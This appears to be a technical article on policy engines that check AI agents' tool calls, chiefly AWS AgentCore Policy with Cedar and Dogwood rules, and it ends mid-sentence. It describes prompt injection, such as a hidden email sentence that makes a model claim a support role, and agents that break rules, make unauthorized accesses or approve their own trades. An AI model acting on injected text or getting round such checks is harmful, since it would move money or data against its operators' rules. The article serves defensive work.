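# Deterministic policy engines that check tool calls in cloud agent services

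## What a policy engine between an agent and its tools does

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that do things like look up an order, send an email or move money. A policy engine is a separate program that checks each action the model requests against written rules and returns a decision to allow or deny it before it runs. Cloud companies now offer these engines alongside their services for building and hosting agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced the general release of its engine on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit was in public preview as of April 2026, and Google's counterpart is its Agent Gateway service.

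### The path of a tool call

Suppose a customer of an online shop types that her lamp arrived broken and asks for her $120 back. Before she typed anything, a client program had fetched a list of tools from a server, probably over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open protocol through which agents list and call tools. As Microsoft describes the process, each tool on the list has a name, a description and a schema for its parameters. The model reads these, picks a tool and writes the arguments. Its output is a short piece of structured text, the tool call:

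`{"name": "process_refund", "arguments": {"order": "A-1043", "amount": 120}}`

No money moves until the orchestrator, an ordinary program around the model, reads this text and sends the request on. In a cloud service, the request may then pass through a gateway, a network service between agents and tools, before it reaches the server that runs the refund function. The result becomes part of the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the model writes its reply to the customer.

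AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* bases its design on the separation between the text a large language model (LLM) produces and the effect of that text. The LLM can affect the outside world only through the orchestrator, so AWS puts the controls at that boundary. Microsoft points out that MCP has no built-in step at which a program checks whether a given agent may call a given tool with given arguments. Anyone who wants a $500 limit on refunds must therefore choose whether to put it in the prompt, the agent's code, the gateway or the tool.

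### Why the prompt is not enough

The easiest option is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The model usually follows them, but AWS re:Post's *Using Strands Hooks to Deterministically Control Your Agent* calls a system prompt "a request, not a guarantee". Decent evidence supports that description, both when an attacker is involved and when none is.

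In a prompt injection attack, attackers hide instructions in an email, a web page or a tool's result, and the model follows them as if the developer had written them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that this flaw may never be fully fixed. A database engine can keep commands apart from data because it handles them differently, but a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between the two. He advises judging the danger by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and concentrating on deterministic safeguards outside the LLM that limit what the system can do.

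Microsoft tested an agent whose safety rules were only in its prompt, using 60 test prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and measured a violation rate of 26.67%. The exact figure deserves little weight because the sample was small and Microsoft was testing the alternative to its own product.

Models also break rules when nobody is attacking them. Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed* reports a test of a library chatbot that had to check whether a book was under recall before renewing it. With the rules summarised in the prompt, the agent passed 82.5% of 600 runs. It skipped the recall check in 43% of the 105 failed runs, even though the prompt prohibited renewing recalled books.

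Larger models do better, but not reliably. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran three then-frontier models on the same airline customer-service tasks with and without a program that enforced the airline's policy. Enforcement raised the success rate from 63.0% to 77.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 78.5% to 86.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the rate fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. The prompt included the full written policy in both conditions, so where enforcement helped, it did more than giving the model the rules had done.

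### Checks in the agent's code, at the gateway and in the tool

A developer can move the rule out of the prompt and into ordinary code that runs just before the orchestrator sends the call. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, this code is a steering handler. The handler inspects the tool's name and arguments and a ledger of every earlier call and its result. It then either lets the call proceed or cancels it and sends the model a sentence of guidance, such as to look up the book's status before retrying.

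The library agent with handlers passed all 600 runs, but the developer wrote the handlers for the same four guidelines that the test scored. A long step-by-step procedure in the prompt did almost as well, at 99.8%, with about three times the input tokens. An AgentCore policy at the gateway, rather than the agent's code, enforced one of the four guidelines, a 30-day cap on renewals.

A demonstration on HackerNoon makes a serious case for putting authorization inside the agent's loop, using the agent framework OpenClaw and Cedar, AWS's open-source authorization language. An agent replans as it works, and one identity may attempt many actions for different reasons, so a single permission granted at the start is a poor fit. In the demonstration, each attempt gets its own decision, and a denial does not end the run. The agent receives the reason, sometimes with a hint about what would be allowed,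 and can pick a safer action, seek approval or give up.

Palumbo and colleagues saw this work in a system of several agents that searched US drug-label records. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorized accesses in 15 runs. With enforcement, the monitor blocked 40 attempts. The agents read the denials, obtained approval and retried, and all 15 final answers were still correct. Mean running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. An agent may also fail to recover from a denial. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes an airline task on which the agent kept receiving the same refusal and failed all five trials.

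To replan, an agent needs a denial that includes a reason, and a gateway can return one as well as the agent's own code can. Even in the HackerNoon demonstration, the agent loop only intercepts the call, and an outside service makes the decision. The main advantage of checking in the agent's code is that it has access to more context than a gateway does. Strands Agents describes a handler that compares a refund request with the underlying order, which blocks a hallucinated amount. However, the team that builds the agent also controls and maintains its handlers, and a second agent that uses the same tool needs its own copy. AWS argues that security logic scattered in this way becomes hard to audit.

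A gateway keeps the rules in one place outside the agent, where a security team can change them without touching the agent's code. Some parts of a request are more trustworthy than others. In AWS's example, the user's role or customer tier comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter, while the refund amount comes from the model. A gateway rule can guarantee that no refund above the limit passes, whatever led the model to attempt one. With only the token and arguments, however, it cannot detect that the model requested a $400 refund for a lamp that cost $120. The guarantee also covers only calls that reach the gateway, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* limits its claim to actions "through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway".

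The tool itself is the last place to check a call, and it often has the most information for doing so because it holds the data. Reddy and colleagues compared two sets of tools from one benchmark. The airline's cancellation tool may check only that a reservation exists, and then cancel a ticket that the airline's policy protects without returning an error. The retail tools check their own preconditions and return an error when a call violates them. Adding four small checking programs in front of the airline tools raised the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, a cheap older model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. Similar checks in front of the retail tools produced no gain (40 successes in 64 runs without them, 37 with them). On the same benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues found an average gain of nearly seven points on the airline tasks and about one on the retail tasks.

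Anyone can host an MCP server, so a company often does not own the tools its agent calls. A tool that issues refunds also has no record of what the agent did with other tools. If the company owns its tools and can build a rule into them, a second check at the gateway may add little for that rule. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends a deterministic check at the gateway for every call, plus human approval for payments, outbound emails and other changes that are hard to reverse.

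### Deterministic and correct

A check is deterministic if it gives the same decision whenever the request, the policies and any recorded history are the same. A deterministic engine may still allow a share sale at ten o'clock and refuse an identical one at noon because the approval has lapsed. The approval in the record is older by noon, so the recorded history is not the same.

A deterministic policy engine lets a security team establish which actions an agent can take, regardless of the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) contrasts such a monitor on tool calls with a filter that tries to keep the model from obeying attacks. The filter only supports a claim about how likely attacks are to succeed, which someone must measure again for every new model. In the paper's tests, 2 of 156 attacks got past the monitor with one small open model and 12 of 156 with a larger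 one. All of them belonged to a single task, in which the policy permitted the call and the harm came from false content. The success rate varied with the model, but the set of attacks that could succeed stayed the same.

A policy engine can still make the wrong decision consistently if its policy is wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, as it stood in April 2026, sets out a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the policy printed beneath it tests for `amount < 500`. A customer who is owed exactly $500 would be refused on every attempt. A neighbouring AWS page words the same rule as "less than $500", which matches the code. A reader can't tell from the policy alone which version the business wanted.

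A deterministic check can consistently enforce a bad rule. Reddy and colleagues measured the results of a check on ticket cancellations and a check on baggage changes, both deterministic. The cancellation check fired 161 times and was right every time. The baggage check fired 42 times, and 40 of those blocks stopped a change that the correct solution required.

A policy engine can also make a wrong decision because the facts it relies on are wrong. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language with a formally verified core, gives the example of a monitor that correctly applies its lookup rule to a compromised address book and approves the wrong recipient. The paper also acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that isn't in the policy.

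Designers must choose what happens when no rule applies. AgentCore denies by default, so it refuses a call unless some policy permits it, and a matching prohibition overrides every permission. If an administrator forgets a permission, the blocked users will complain. The checks of Reddy and colleagues let a call run unless one of them blocks it, and the call also runs if a check crashes. A forgotten rule there prompts no complaint and may lead to a loss. Deny by default is safer for payments, but it protects only against omissions, so a permission written too broadly still lets the call through.

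### Four test rules

Products in this field are easier to compare on fixed work than on their lists of features. Four business rules, of rising difficulty, serve for that:

1. Only support staff may issue refunds, and only up to $500.
2. Shares may be sold only if a matching approval was recorded in the past hour.
3. Transfers may not total more than $5,000 in a day.
4. Unreleased financial results may not be emailed outside the company.

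The refund rule depends on the caller's role, which comes from the token, and the refund amount, which comes from the tool call. An engine can evaluate the rule from the current request alone, so the rule is stateless. The $500 limit is inclusive. It applies to each refund but not to the total, so ten refunds of $500 to the same customer all satisfy the rule.

For the share sale, the engine needs a record of what happened earlier. A request to sell 100 shares looks the same whether or not anyone approved it, so the engine must check for an approval of the same stock and quantity within the hour. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, as InfoQ (2026) explains, so it cannot express this rule. AWS added an extension named Dogwood for temporal rules, whose decisions depend on earlier calls in the same session. AWS's *Temporal policies* uses nearly the same rule as its example.

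Enforcing the transfer limit requires a running total. A $3,000 transfer that would be allowed in the morning must be refused in the afternoon if $2,500 has gone out in between. The rule also doesn't specify whose transfers count, or whether a day means a calendar day or any 24 hours. Whether a product can enforce the rule depends on these details. AWS, for example, keeps its history per session, under a session ID that the caller supplies, so the count restarts with each new session.

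The email rule is the hard one because it depends on what a text means. The recipient's address is an argument of the tool call, so any engine can compare its domain with a list. It is harder to tell whether the body contains unreleased results. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested a similar case, in which a user has the agent read a partner overview and then a third-quarter report, and asks it to send a combined summary to an outside partner. The company's records mark the report as confidential, but nothing the agent can see indicates this. Across 60 risky cases of this general kind, five models each carried out the forbidden action in 54 to 59.

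Labels on documents help a great deal. An enforcement program with access to the company's records about files and people reached 93.0% accuracy against human reviewers' judgments, compared with 68.8% for a filter that examined only the content. But labels apply to files, and a user can type the revenue figure straight into the chat. Tracking which files the agent has read won't detect this, so a program has to check the email itself. Matching known figures or phrases will catch a copy. Another language model would probably have to check for a paraphrase, and the decision would then again depend on how a model interprets text.

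## Amazon AgentCore Policy and the Cedar language

Policy is the part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's set of services for building and hosting agents, that checks tool calls. AWS announced a preview in December 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, and made Policy generally available in thirteen AWS Regions on 3 March 2026. Administrators write the rules in Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS contributed Cedar to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in late 2025.

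AWS has since adopted Dogwood as the standard language for writing policies, and it adds conditions on earlier calls. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide* as of October 2026, every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so companies do not have to rewrite their existing Cedar policies.

An administrator sets up a gateway, one or more targets behind it, and a policy engine. A target supplies the tools and can be an MCP server, a web API or a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand). One policy engine can serve several gateways.

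The gateway requests a decision from the engine on every tool call, and it needs permission to do so from Identity and Access Management (IAM), AWS's system of accounts and roles. If the gateway's role lacks this permission, the gateway refuses every call, including calls that a policy permits, which is the right way to fail for a tool that pays out money. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* warns that gateways created with AgentCore's command-line tool start without the permission, so a new customer may well run into this failure first.

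### A refund request, step by step

The first test rule lets only support staff issue refunds, and only up to $500. Suppose Dana, who works in support, asks an agent to refund $450 on an order. The gateway receives two inputs from different sources.

One is Dana's token. When she signed in, her company's identity provider issued a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a signed list of claims about her. The client program attaches it to the request. Decoded, it looks like this:

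```
{
  "sub": "user-123",
  "username": "dana",
  "role": "support"
}
```

The other is the tool call, with arguments that the model wrote:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "RefundTarget___process_refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "B-2207", "amount": 450 }
  }
}
```

The gateway builds a Cedar request out of the two. AWS's *Policy Overview* works through the same translation for a refund of the same size:

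```
principal  AgentCore::OAuthUser::"user-123"
           tags: username = "dana", role = "support"
action     AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund"
resource   AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
context    { "input": { "order": "B-2207", "amount": 450 } }
```

OAuth is the standard identity providers use to issue such tokens. An ARN (Amazon Resource Name) is the unique identifier of anything a customer creates on AWS. The resource is the gateway, not the order, whose number is only an argument. This surprises people who know Cedar from other uses.

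A policy for the rule can then read as follows:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The part in round brackets is the scope, which specifies the kind of caller, the tool and the gateway. The `when` clause adds conditions, and `&&` means all of them must hold. AWS's December 2025 announcement includes a policy with the same structure and a limit of less than $200.

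The version here also has a lower bound because an upper limit alone allows negative refunds. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy 实战*, independent tester chaosreload (2026) describes sending refunds through a live gateway in March 2026 under a policy that only required the amount to be less than $1,000. A refund of minus $100 went through. Depending on the tool, a negative refund might charge the customer or do nothing, but people who ask for refunds "up to" a limit don't intend to allow one.

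The engine reaches these decisions on four requests:

| Caller's role | Amount | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| support | $450 | Allow | Every condition holds |
| support | $500 | Allow | `<=` includes the limit; `<` would refuse it |
| support | $900 | Deny | The amount condition fails, so no permit matches |
| no role claim | $450 | Deny | `hasTag` is false, so no permit matches |

Nothing in the policy prohibits a $900 refund. The engine refuses it because no policy permits it.

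### How permits and forbids combine

A matching forbid overrides every permit. chaosreload tested this by putting a permit for refunds below $1,000 and a forbid for refunds of $500 or more on the same gateway. A refund of $499.99 passed. Refunds of $500 and $750 failed, although the permit matched both. A refund of $1,000 also failed, but the permit did not match it.

The order of Cedar policies does not affect the decision. In many firewalls, the first matching rule decides, so moving a rule can let through traffic that was previously blocked. Cedar policies do not refer to each other, so adding a permit can only widen what an agent may do, and adding a forbid can only narrow it.

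This has a consequence for the $500 limit. Suppose another team later writes a permit that lets everyone in a pilot project call every tool on the gateway. Dana joins the pilot, and her $900 refund now passes. The refund policy doesn't match her request, but a permit that fails to match is not a prohibition, and the other permit is enough. If the company wants the limit to hold whatever anyone adds later, it should write the limit as a forbid:

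```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when { 500 < context.input.amount };
```

A policy author can add an exception to a `forbid` policy with an `unless` clause, such as one for managers. AWS cautions that the clause only lifts the prohibition, so managers still need a separate `permit` policy before a large refund goes through.

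A forbid policy with no conditions blocks every request, and AWS's *Common policy patterns* offers one as an emergency shutdown for a whole gateway. Creating it may be harder than it looks. AWS requires a special administrator's permission for policies that cover all gateways, and the troubleshooting advice in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* states that Cedar policies fail validation if they don't name a gateway. A team that relies on this policy may want to try creating it before an incident. Policy changes also take a few seconds to reach live traffic.

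Cedar has no loops, and a Cedar policy cannot store a value, call another service or alter the request. Evaluation therefore always finishes, and AWS says that in common cases its time is O(n), growing in proportion to the size of the input. The same restrictions let a separate program analyse policies mathematically before deployment. They also mean that a policy can use only facts in the principal, action, resource or context.

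### Claims in the token and arguments from the model

In the refund policy, the role and the amount sit side by side and look alike. They are very different as evidence.

The identity provider signs the token with a private key. If anyone changes "sales" to "support" in the token, the signature no longer matches, and the service that checks it rejects the token. AWS describes this check for AgentCore Runtime, the service that hosts agents. Sample code from Teleport, an access-control vendor, relies on the gateway having done the same check. The client program attaches the token, so an attacker who controls everything the model writes still controls only the tool's name and its arguments.

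Suppose the refund tool had a parameter called `requester_role`, and the policy tested `context.input.requester_role == "support"`. The policy would be valid Cedar and would pass a casual review. But a sentence hidden in a customer's email could cause the model to fill in "support", and the refund would go through. A reviewer can catch this by checking that every condition about who is asking begins with `principal`.

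The model also supplies the amount, but this does no harm because the tool pays out the same number that the engine checked. If the model writes 450, the tool pays 450. An argument is good evidence only of what the call will do.

AWS's examples sometimes ignore this difference. An example showing that the sequence of policies doesn't matter includes a policy that forbids refunds more than 90 days after purchase, and this policy takes the order date from the tool's arguments. If the model supplies the wrong date, by mistake or because an attacker has misled it, an old order can appear recent. The tool could more safely look up the date from the order number, but then the gateway would have no date to check.

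A policy can also require a tool argument to match a claim in the token. One risk AWS names is that an agent looks up one customer's data during another customer's session. If the token has a `customer_id` claim, the condition `context.input.customer_id == principal.getTag("customer_id")` prevents this, whatever the model writes.

The principal that a policy checks depends on whose token the request carries. In chaosreload's test, the token came from OAuth's client-credentials flow, in which a program signs in as itself, so the principal was the program's ID. If a company connects its agent that way, every employee's request has the same identity. A rule that only support staff may issue refunds then becomes a rule that only the support application may issue them, which is weaker if other people can use the application.

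### The schema and the two kinds of caller

Every policy has to fit a schema, a description of which tools, parameters and types exist. Nobody writes it by hand. AWS generates it from the gateway's tool manifest, the same list of names and parameters that the model reads. In the manifest of AWS's refund tutorial, the target is `RefundTarget`, the tool is `process_refund`, and there is one required parameter, a whole number called `amount`. The resulting Cedar action has the target's name, three underscores and the tool's name. (Several AWS examples have two underscores. The October 2026 tutorial has three, as did the policies in chaosreload's test.)

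AWS's *Schema constraints* maps string parameters to Cedar's String type, integer to Long, boolean to Bool and number to Decimal. A policy that misspells `amount`, or compares it with a string, fails when the administrator tries to create it rather than after it is in use.

Cedar's numeric types complicate limits on money. If the manifest declares the amount as an integer, `<= 500` works, but the tool can't refund $49.99. If it declares a number, the policy author has to write `context.input.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("500.0"))`. In the March 2026 test, a tool with a number parameter accepted 500.0 but produced an evaluation error for 500, because Cedar treated 500, which has no decimal point, as a Long. A model can easily write either form. AWS may have fixed this since, but a team can avoid the problem by declaring the amount as an integer number of cents and setting the limit at 50000.

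The way callers sign in to the gateway determines what a policy can check about them. With OAuth, the principal is an `OAuthUser`, whose ID comes from the token's `sub` claim and whose tags hold the other claims. With AWS IAM, the principal is an `IamEntity`, which has the caller's ARN as its ID and no tags.

The refund rule is awkward to write for IAM callers. Only the role name in the ARN shows that someone works in support, so the policy has to match text, for example `principal.id like "*role/SupportStaff*"`. That pattern also matches a role called SupportStaffTrainee. If an agent uses one IAM role for all its users, the policy can't distinguish between them. IAM is good enough for a rule about which agent may use a tool, but OAuth is better for rules about people.

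A gateway can also run without sign-in. In March, chaosreload found that policy evaluation failed on such gateways. In its October tutorial, AWS sets one up and expects policies to work on it, so the behaviour has presumably changed. Policies still cannot test a role without a token. AWS recommends this setup only for trying things out.

### Whether a policy can read the clock

Ordinary AgentCore policies can read the current time, although older AWS documentation contradicts this. The October 2026 authoring guide includes a group of time-based rules that read `context.system.now` in an ordinary `when` clause, and AWS classes them as plain Cedar. The August 2026 version of *Schema constraints* listed `context.input` as the only context that an ordinary policy could read, and the February 2026 *Policy Overview* went further by ruling out comparisons of dates and times.

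AWS's *Time-based 政策支持* gives the syntax. This condition allows a call only between nine and five:

```
duration("9h") <= context.system.now.toTime() &&
context.system.now.toTime() <= duration("17h")
```

The engine uses only Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and does not convert time zones. If a London shop writes its opening hours into a policy using winter time, they will be an hour off throughout the summer unless someone edits the policy twice a year.

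Rules like this remain stateless, because the gateway supplies the time as one more fact in the request.

### Tools that the agent never sees

When an agent's client requests the gateway's list of tools, the gateway has the caller's identity and the list, but no arguments for a tool call yet. Cedar can evaluate a policy with part of the request missing, which AWS calls partial evaluation.

In the refund policy, the role condition is false for a caller from sales. All the conditions must hold, so no amount could make the permit match, and the gateway leaves `process_refund` off the list. For Dana the role condition is true, leaving only `amount > 0 && amount <= 500`. Some amounts satisfy that, so the gateway lists the tool for her agent.

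Hiding a tool from the agent mainly reduces the number of calls that would be refused and keeps irrelevant descriptions out of the prompt. The protection comes from the gateway's check, which would still refuse a call to the hidden tool. AWS claims that hiding tools removes an entire class of risk, because a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists. This is a little overstated, since a model could pick up the tool's name from a document or an earlier conversation, or guess it.

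The manifest for Dana's agent includes the tool but not the $500 limit, which is in the policy. Unless the developer repeats the limit in the tool's description, the model's first indication of it will be a refused call.

Filtering can also confuse developers. Because the engine denies by default, a newly added tool that no policy permits yet is missing from the list rather than marked as forbidden. A developer may then look for a fault in the server.

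### Log-only mode and enforcement

An administrator attaches a policy engine to a gateway in one of two modes. In enforce mode, the gateway allows or blocks each call according to the engine's decision. In log-only mode, the gateway records the decision but lets the call through even if the engine denies it. In chaosreload's test, a $2,000 refund against a $1,000 limit failed in enforce mode and succeeded in log-only mode.

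Individual policies have a similar setting, described in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. Each policy is either active (the default) or log-only. An administrator can therefore test one new rule on real traffic while the others stay in force. The engine's mode takes precedence, so an active policy in a log-only engine blocks nothing.

For each log-only policy, AWS counts how many requests matched it and how many decisions it would have reversed. The second count matters more, because a draft forbid policy that would have reversed no decisions over several weeks is unlikely to disrupt anyone's work once active.

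But the count only measures what would change if this one policy were added to the active ones. Suppose a company permits refunds up to $1,000 and wants to lower the limit to $500. If it writes a new permit for $500 and runs it in log-only mode next to the old one, it will count no reversals, because the old permit already allows everything the new one covers. Refunds above $500 will be denied only after somebody deletes the old permit. To measure that effect beforehand, the company should test a draft forbid for amounts above $500.

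Test results can also mislead when two log-only policies depend on each other, because AWS compares each one only with the active policies. Suppose a team adds a log-only permit for a new tool and a log-only forbid for some uses of it. The forbid will show no reversals, since nobody is allowed to use the tool yet, but it will start blocking calls once both policies are active.

An empty log may also mean that log-only mode is failing silently. AWS warns that this can happen when the gateway's role lacks permission to read the policy engine's configuration, and that the fault only becomes apparent after the switch to enforce mode. Sending one call that should fail and finding it in the log quickly rules this out.

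### Limits on size and expression

AWS's *Limitations* gives these figures:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Pattern matching | `*` wildcards only, no regular expressions |
| Fractions | Four decimal places, no floating-point numbers |
| One policy | 10 KB |
| All policies for one resource within an engine | 200 KB |
| Schema for all gateways on one engine | Under 400 KB |
| Policies per engine | 1,000 |
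| Policy engines per account | 1,000 |

A busy gateway would reach the 200 KB limit on total policy size before the limit of 1,000 policies. The refund policy above is about 360 characters long with a full ARN, so about 550 policies of that length would use up the 200 KB. The 10 KB limit on a single policy is generous for hand-written rules, but a policy that lists thousands of permitted account numbers would exceed it.

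A gateway's tools, not its policies, determine how much of the schema limit it uses. According to AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway can have 100 targets by default, with up to 1,000 tools on each. A single target with 1,000 tools would leave about 400 bytes of schema per tool, which is not much for a tool with a dozen nested parameters. AWS advises removing unused tools or giving different gateways their own engines. It has already raised the limit once, from 200 KB in February 2026.

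Four decimal places are plenty for dollars. They are too few for a broker that records fractional shares to six places.

The lack of regular expressions matters most when one string holds several values. An OAuth token often lists its permissions, or scopes, in a single string, such as "refund:write admin:read". To check for one scope, AWS puts wildcards on both sides of its name, as in `like "*payment:process*"`. That pattern also matches a lesser scope called `payment:process-draft`, if the company has one. The company can avoid this by choosing scope names that don't contain one another, or by using a separate claim for the role.

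### Custom code in interceptors

Cedar can't fetch data or rewrite a request, but a customer can do both with an interceptor, a Lambda function that the gateway runs on a request before it reaches the tool, or on the response on its way back. Interceptors are slightly older than Policy. When the Policy preview came out, Jinno noted in *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that a custom interceptor had until then been the only way to control which users could call which tools.

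AgentCore Policy now works with Lambda interceptors. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes a design for a data service shared by several client companies. An interceptor takes the user's token, checks a table of which tools each role at each company may use, and issues a new token with claims that name the company. The policy engine then decides whether to allow the tool call. If it does, the tool queries the data with the narrower credentials, and AWS Lake Formation, a data permissions service, restricts which rows and columns are returned.

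An interceptor could also stop the $400 refund for a $120 lamp, which a gateway rule alone can't detect. It could look up the order and add the price as an argument, and a Cedar policy could require that the refund not exceed that price. The manifest would have to declare the price as a parameter, since policies can only refer to declared parameters. The model would then see the parameter and might fill it in, so the interceptor must always overwrite its value.

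Teleport's sample code does something similar with identity, adding the user's name and roles to the tool's arguments. It decodes the token without checking the signature, assuming the gateway has already checked it. That is reasonable as long as only the gateway can call the function, because any other program that could call it could claim to be any user.

An interceptor can do anything that ordinary code can, including loop forever, crash or return different results for the same request. AWS chose Cedar partly because general-purpose languages are hard to analyse, and a company that puts its rules in interceptors has the same problem. It makes more sense to use an interceptor to fetch facts and leave the decision to a Cedar policy, which an auditor can read.

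### The other three test rules in plain Cedar

Plain Cedar cannot express the share-sale rule, because the request contains no record of an earlier approval. Adding an `approval_id` parameter doesn't help, because the model would write the value and the engine cannot look it up. The rule needs either Dogwood or an interceptor that searches the company's own records for the approval and rejects the sale if there is none.

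The daily transfer limit fails for the same reason. A policy can refuse any single transfer above $5,000, but it still allows any number of $3,000 transfers in a day. Lowering the cap per transfer slows the loss but doesn't limit the total.

Cedar can only partly enforce the email rule. If the tool takes one recipient per call, the condition `context.input.to like "*@example.com"` keeps mail inside the company. If the tool accepts several addresses in one string, "rival@other.com, bob@example.com" also matches, and the email goes to both addresses. If the tool takes a list, Cedar can't test each address against a pattern because it has no loops. It can only compare the whole list with a fixed set of approved addresses. The simplest fix is a tool that sends to one address at a time.

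A policy can detect the unreleased results themselves only by searching the body for a specific phrase, such as "third-quarter revenue", so it misses paraphrases.

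## Amazon's rules over a sequence of calls

The test rules on share sales and daily transfers both depend on earlier calls, which plain Cedar cannot access. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, its open-source extension of Cedar for such rules, and started supporting it in AgentCore as "temporal policies". AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer's account and then sends money to a different account number. A stateless check would allow each call. AWS lists temporal policies as available in 16 Regions and does not label them a preview.

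### Events and conditions

An engine with temporal policies keeps a log of the calls in each session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds of event:

| Event | When the engine records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | It authorizes a call | The call's inputs |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | The inputs and the tool's outputs |
| `error` | It denies the call, or the tool returns an error | The inputs |

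A temporal condition specifies a kind of event, a time window and the values the event's fields must have. It can also compare those fields with the current request, so a policy can require that a transfer go to an account the agent has looked up. The condition goes in a `when temporal` block, alongside or instead of Cedar's ordinary `when`. Permits and forbids combine as they do in Cedar.

AgentCore has four temporal operators. `formerly within` is true if a matching event occurred in the window, and `since within` is true if a condition has held since a matching event. `count` counts the matching events, and `sum` adds up a number from each of them.

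The operators come from metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for statements about timed sequences of events. "Metric" means that the statements can include time limits, and "first-order" means that they can include variables, such as an amount. Suppose the events in the log have numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and t(i) is the time of event i. Then "A since within d B" is true at event i if there is an event j, no later than i, for which

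- t(i) − t(j) ≤ d,
- B is true at event j, and
- A is true at every event after j, up to and including i.

"Formerly within d B" is the special case in which A is always true. Event i is the request being checked, so the log includes the current call as well as past ones. This causes several of the traps below.

Cedar still makes the final decision. According to InfoQ, the interpreter uses the log to check whether each temporal condition is true, then adds the result to the request's context, where Cedar reads it like any other fact.

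### The share-sale rule

AWS's example policy for share sales fits the second test rule almost exactly. With tool names in the form that a gateway generates, it looks like this:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"BrokerTarget___sell_shares",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"BrokerTarget___approve_sale"::response{
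      eventResource: resource,
      output.approved: true,
      input.shares: context.input.shares,
      input.stock: context.input.stock
    }
};
```

On each line in the inner brackets, the left side refers to the earlier approval and the right side is the value it must have. `context.input.stock` is the stock in the current sale. Every temporal condition must include the `eventResource` line, which restricts the match to calls through the same gateway.

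Suppose the approval tool approves a sale of 100 Acme shares at 10:00, and the agent then attempts several sales:

| Time | Attempted sale | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | 100 Acme | Allow | Stock, quantity and time all match |
| 10:25 | 150 Acme | Deny | The approval was for 100 |
| 10:30 | 100 Birch | Deny | The approval was for Acme |
| 10:40 | 100 Acme | Allow | The same approval still matches |
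| 11:05 | 100 Acme | Deny | The approval is over an hour old |

A sale of 50 Acme shares would also fail, because the quantities must be equal. The company also needs an ordinary permit for `approve_sale`. Without one, the engine denies the approval call and records it as an error, so no sale can match.

The 10:40 sale obeys the test rule as written, but a company that approves a sale of 100 shares probably doesn't mean to sell 200. The `since` operator can limit each approval to one sale:

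```
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"BrokerTarget___sell_shares"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.stock: context.input.stock
  }
  since within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"BrokerTarget___approve_sale"::response{
      (same four lines as before)
    }
};
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so this requires that no sale of the stock has completed since a matching approval. The condition has to refer to the sale's response. If it referred to the request instead, the current request would make it false, and the agent could never sell anything.

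The policy takes `approved` from the approval tool's output, which the model doesn't write. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a worked example about a private bank, uses a weaker policy for large trades. It accepts a completed `approve_trade` call whose *input* status is "approved". Unless another policy blocks the agent from calling that tool, the model can set that status itself and approve its own trade.

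A manager can't approve the sale by calling the tool from her own account. AgentCore identifies a session by the caller's identity as well as the session ID, so her call would go into a different history from the trader's. The trader's agent has to call `approve_sale`, and the tool has to get the manager's answer through some other channel and return it, so the rule is only as reliable as the tool. According to AWS, `count` counts events and can't check whether they came from different callers, so a company that wants two people to approve a sale has to build that into the tool as well.

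### Three transfers at once

If the agent sends two identical sales at the same moment, the one-sale-per-approval policy lets both through on one approval, because neither has completed when the engine checks the other. AWS illustrates the same problem with an example that InfoQ retells. A policy is supposed to cap total transfers at $5,000, but three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has finished.

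Adapted from AWS's budget policy, a rule for the cap could read:

```
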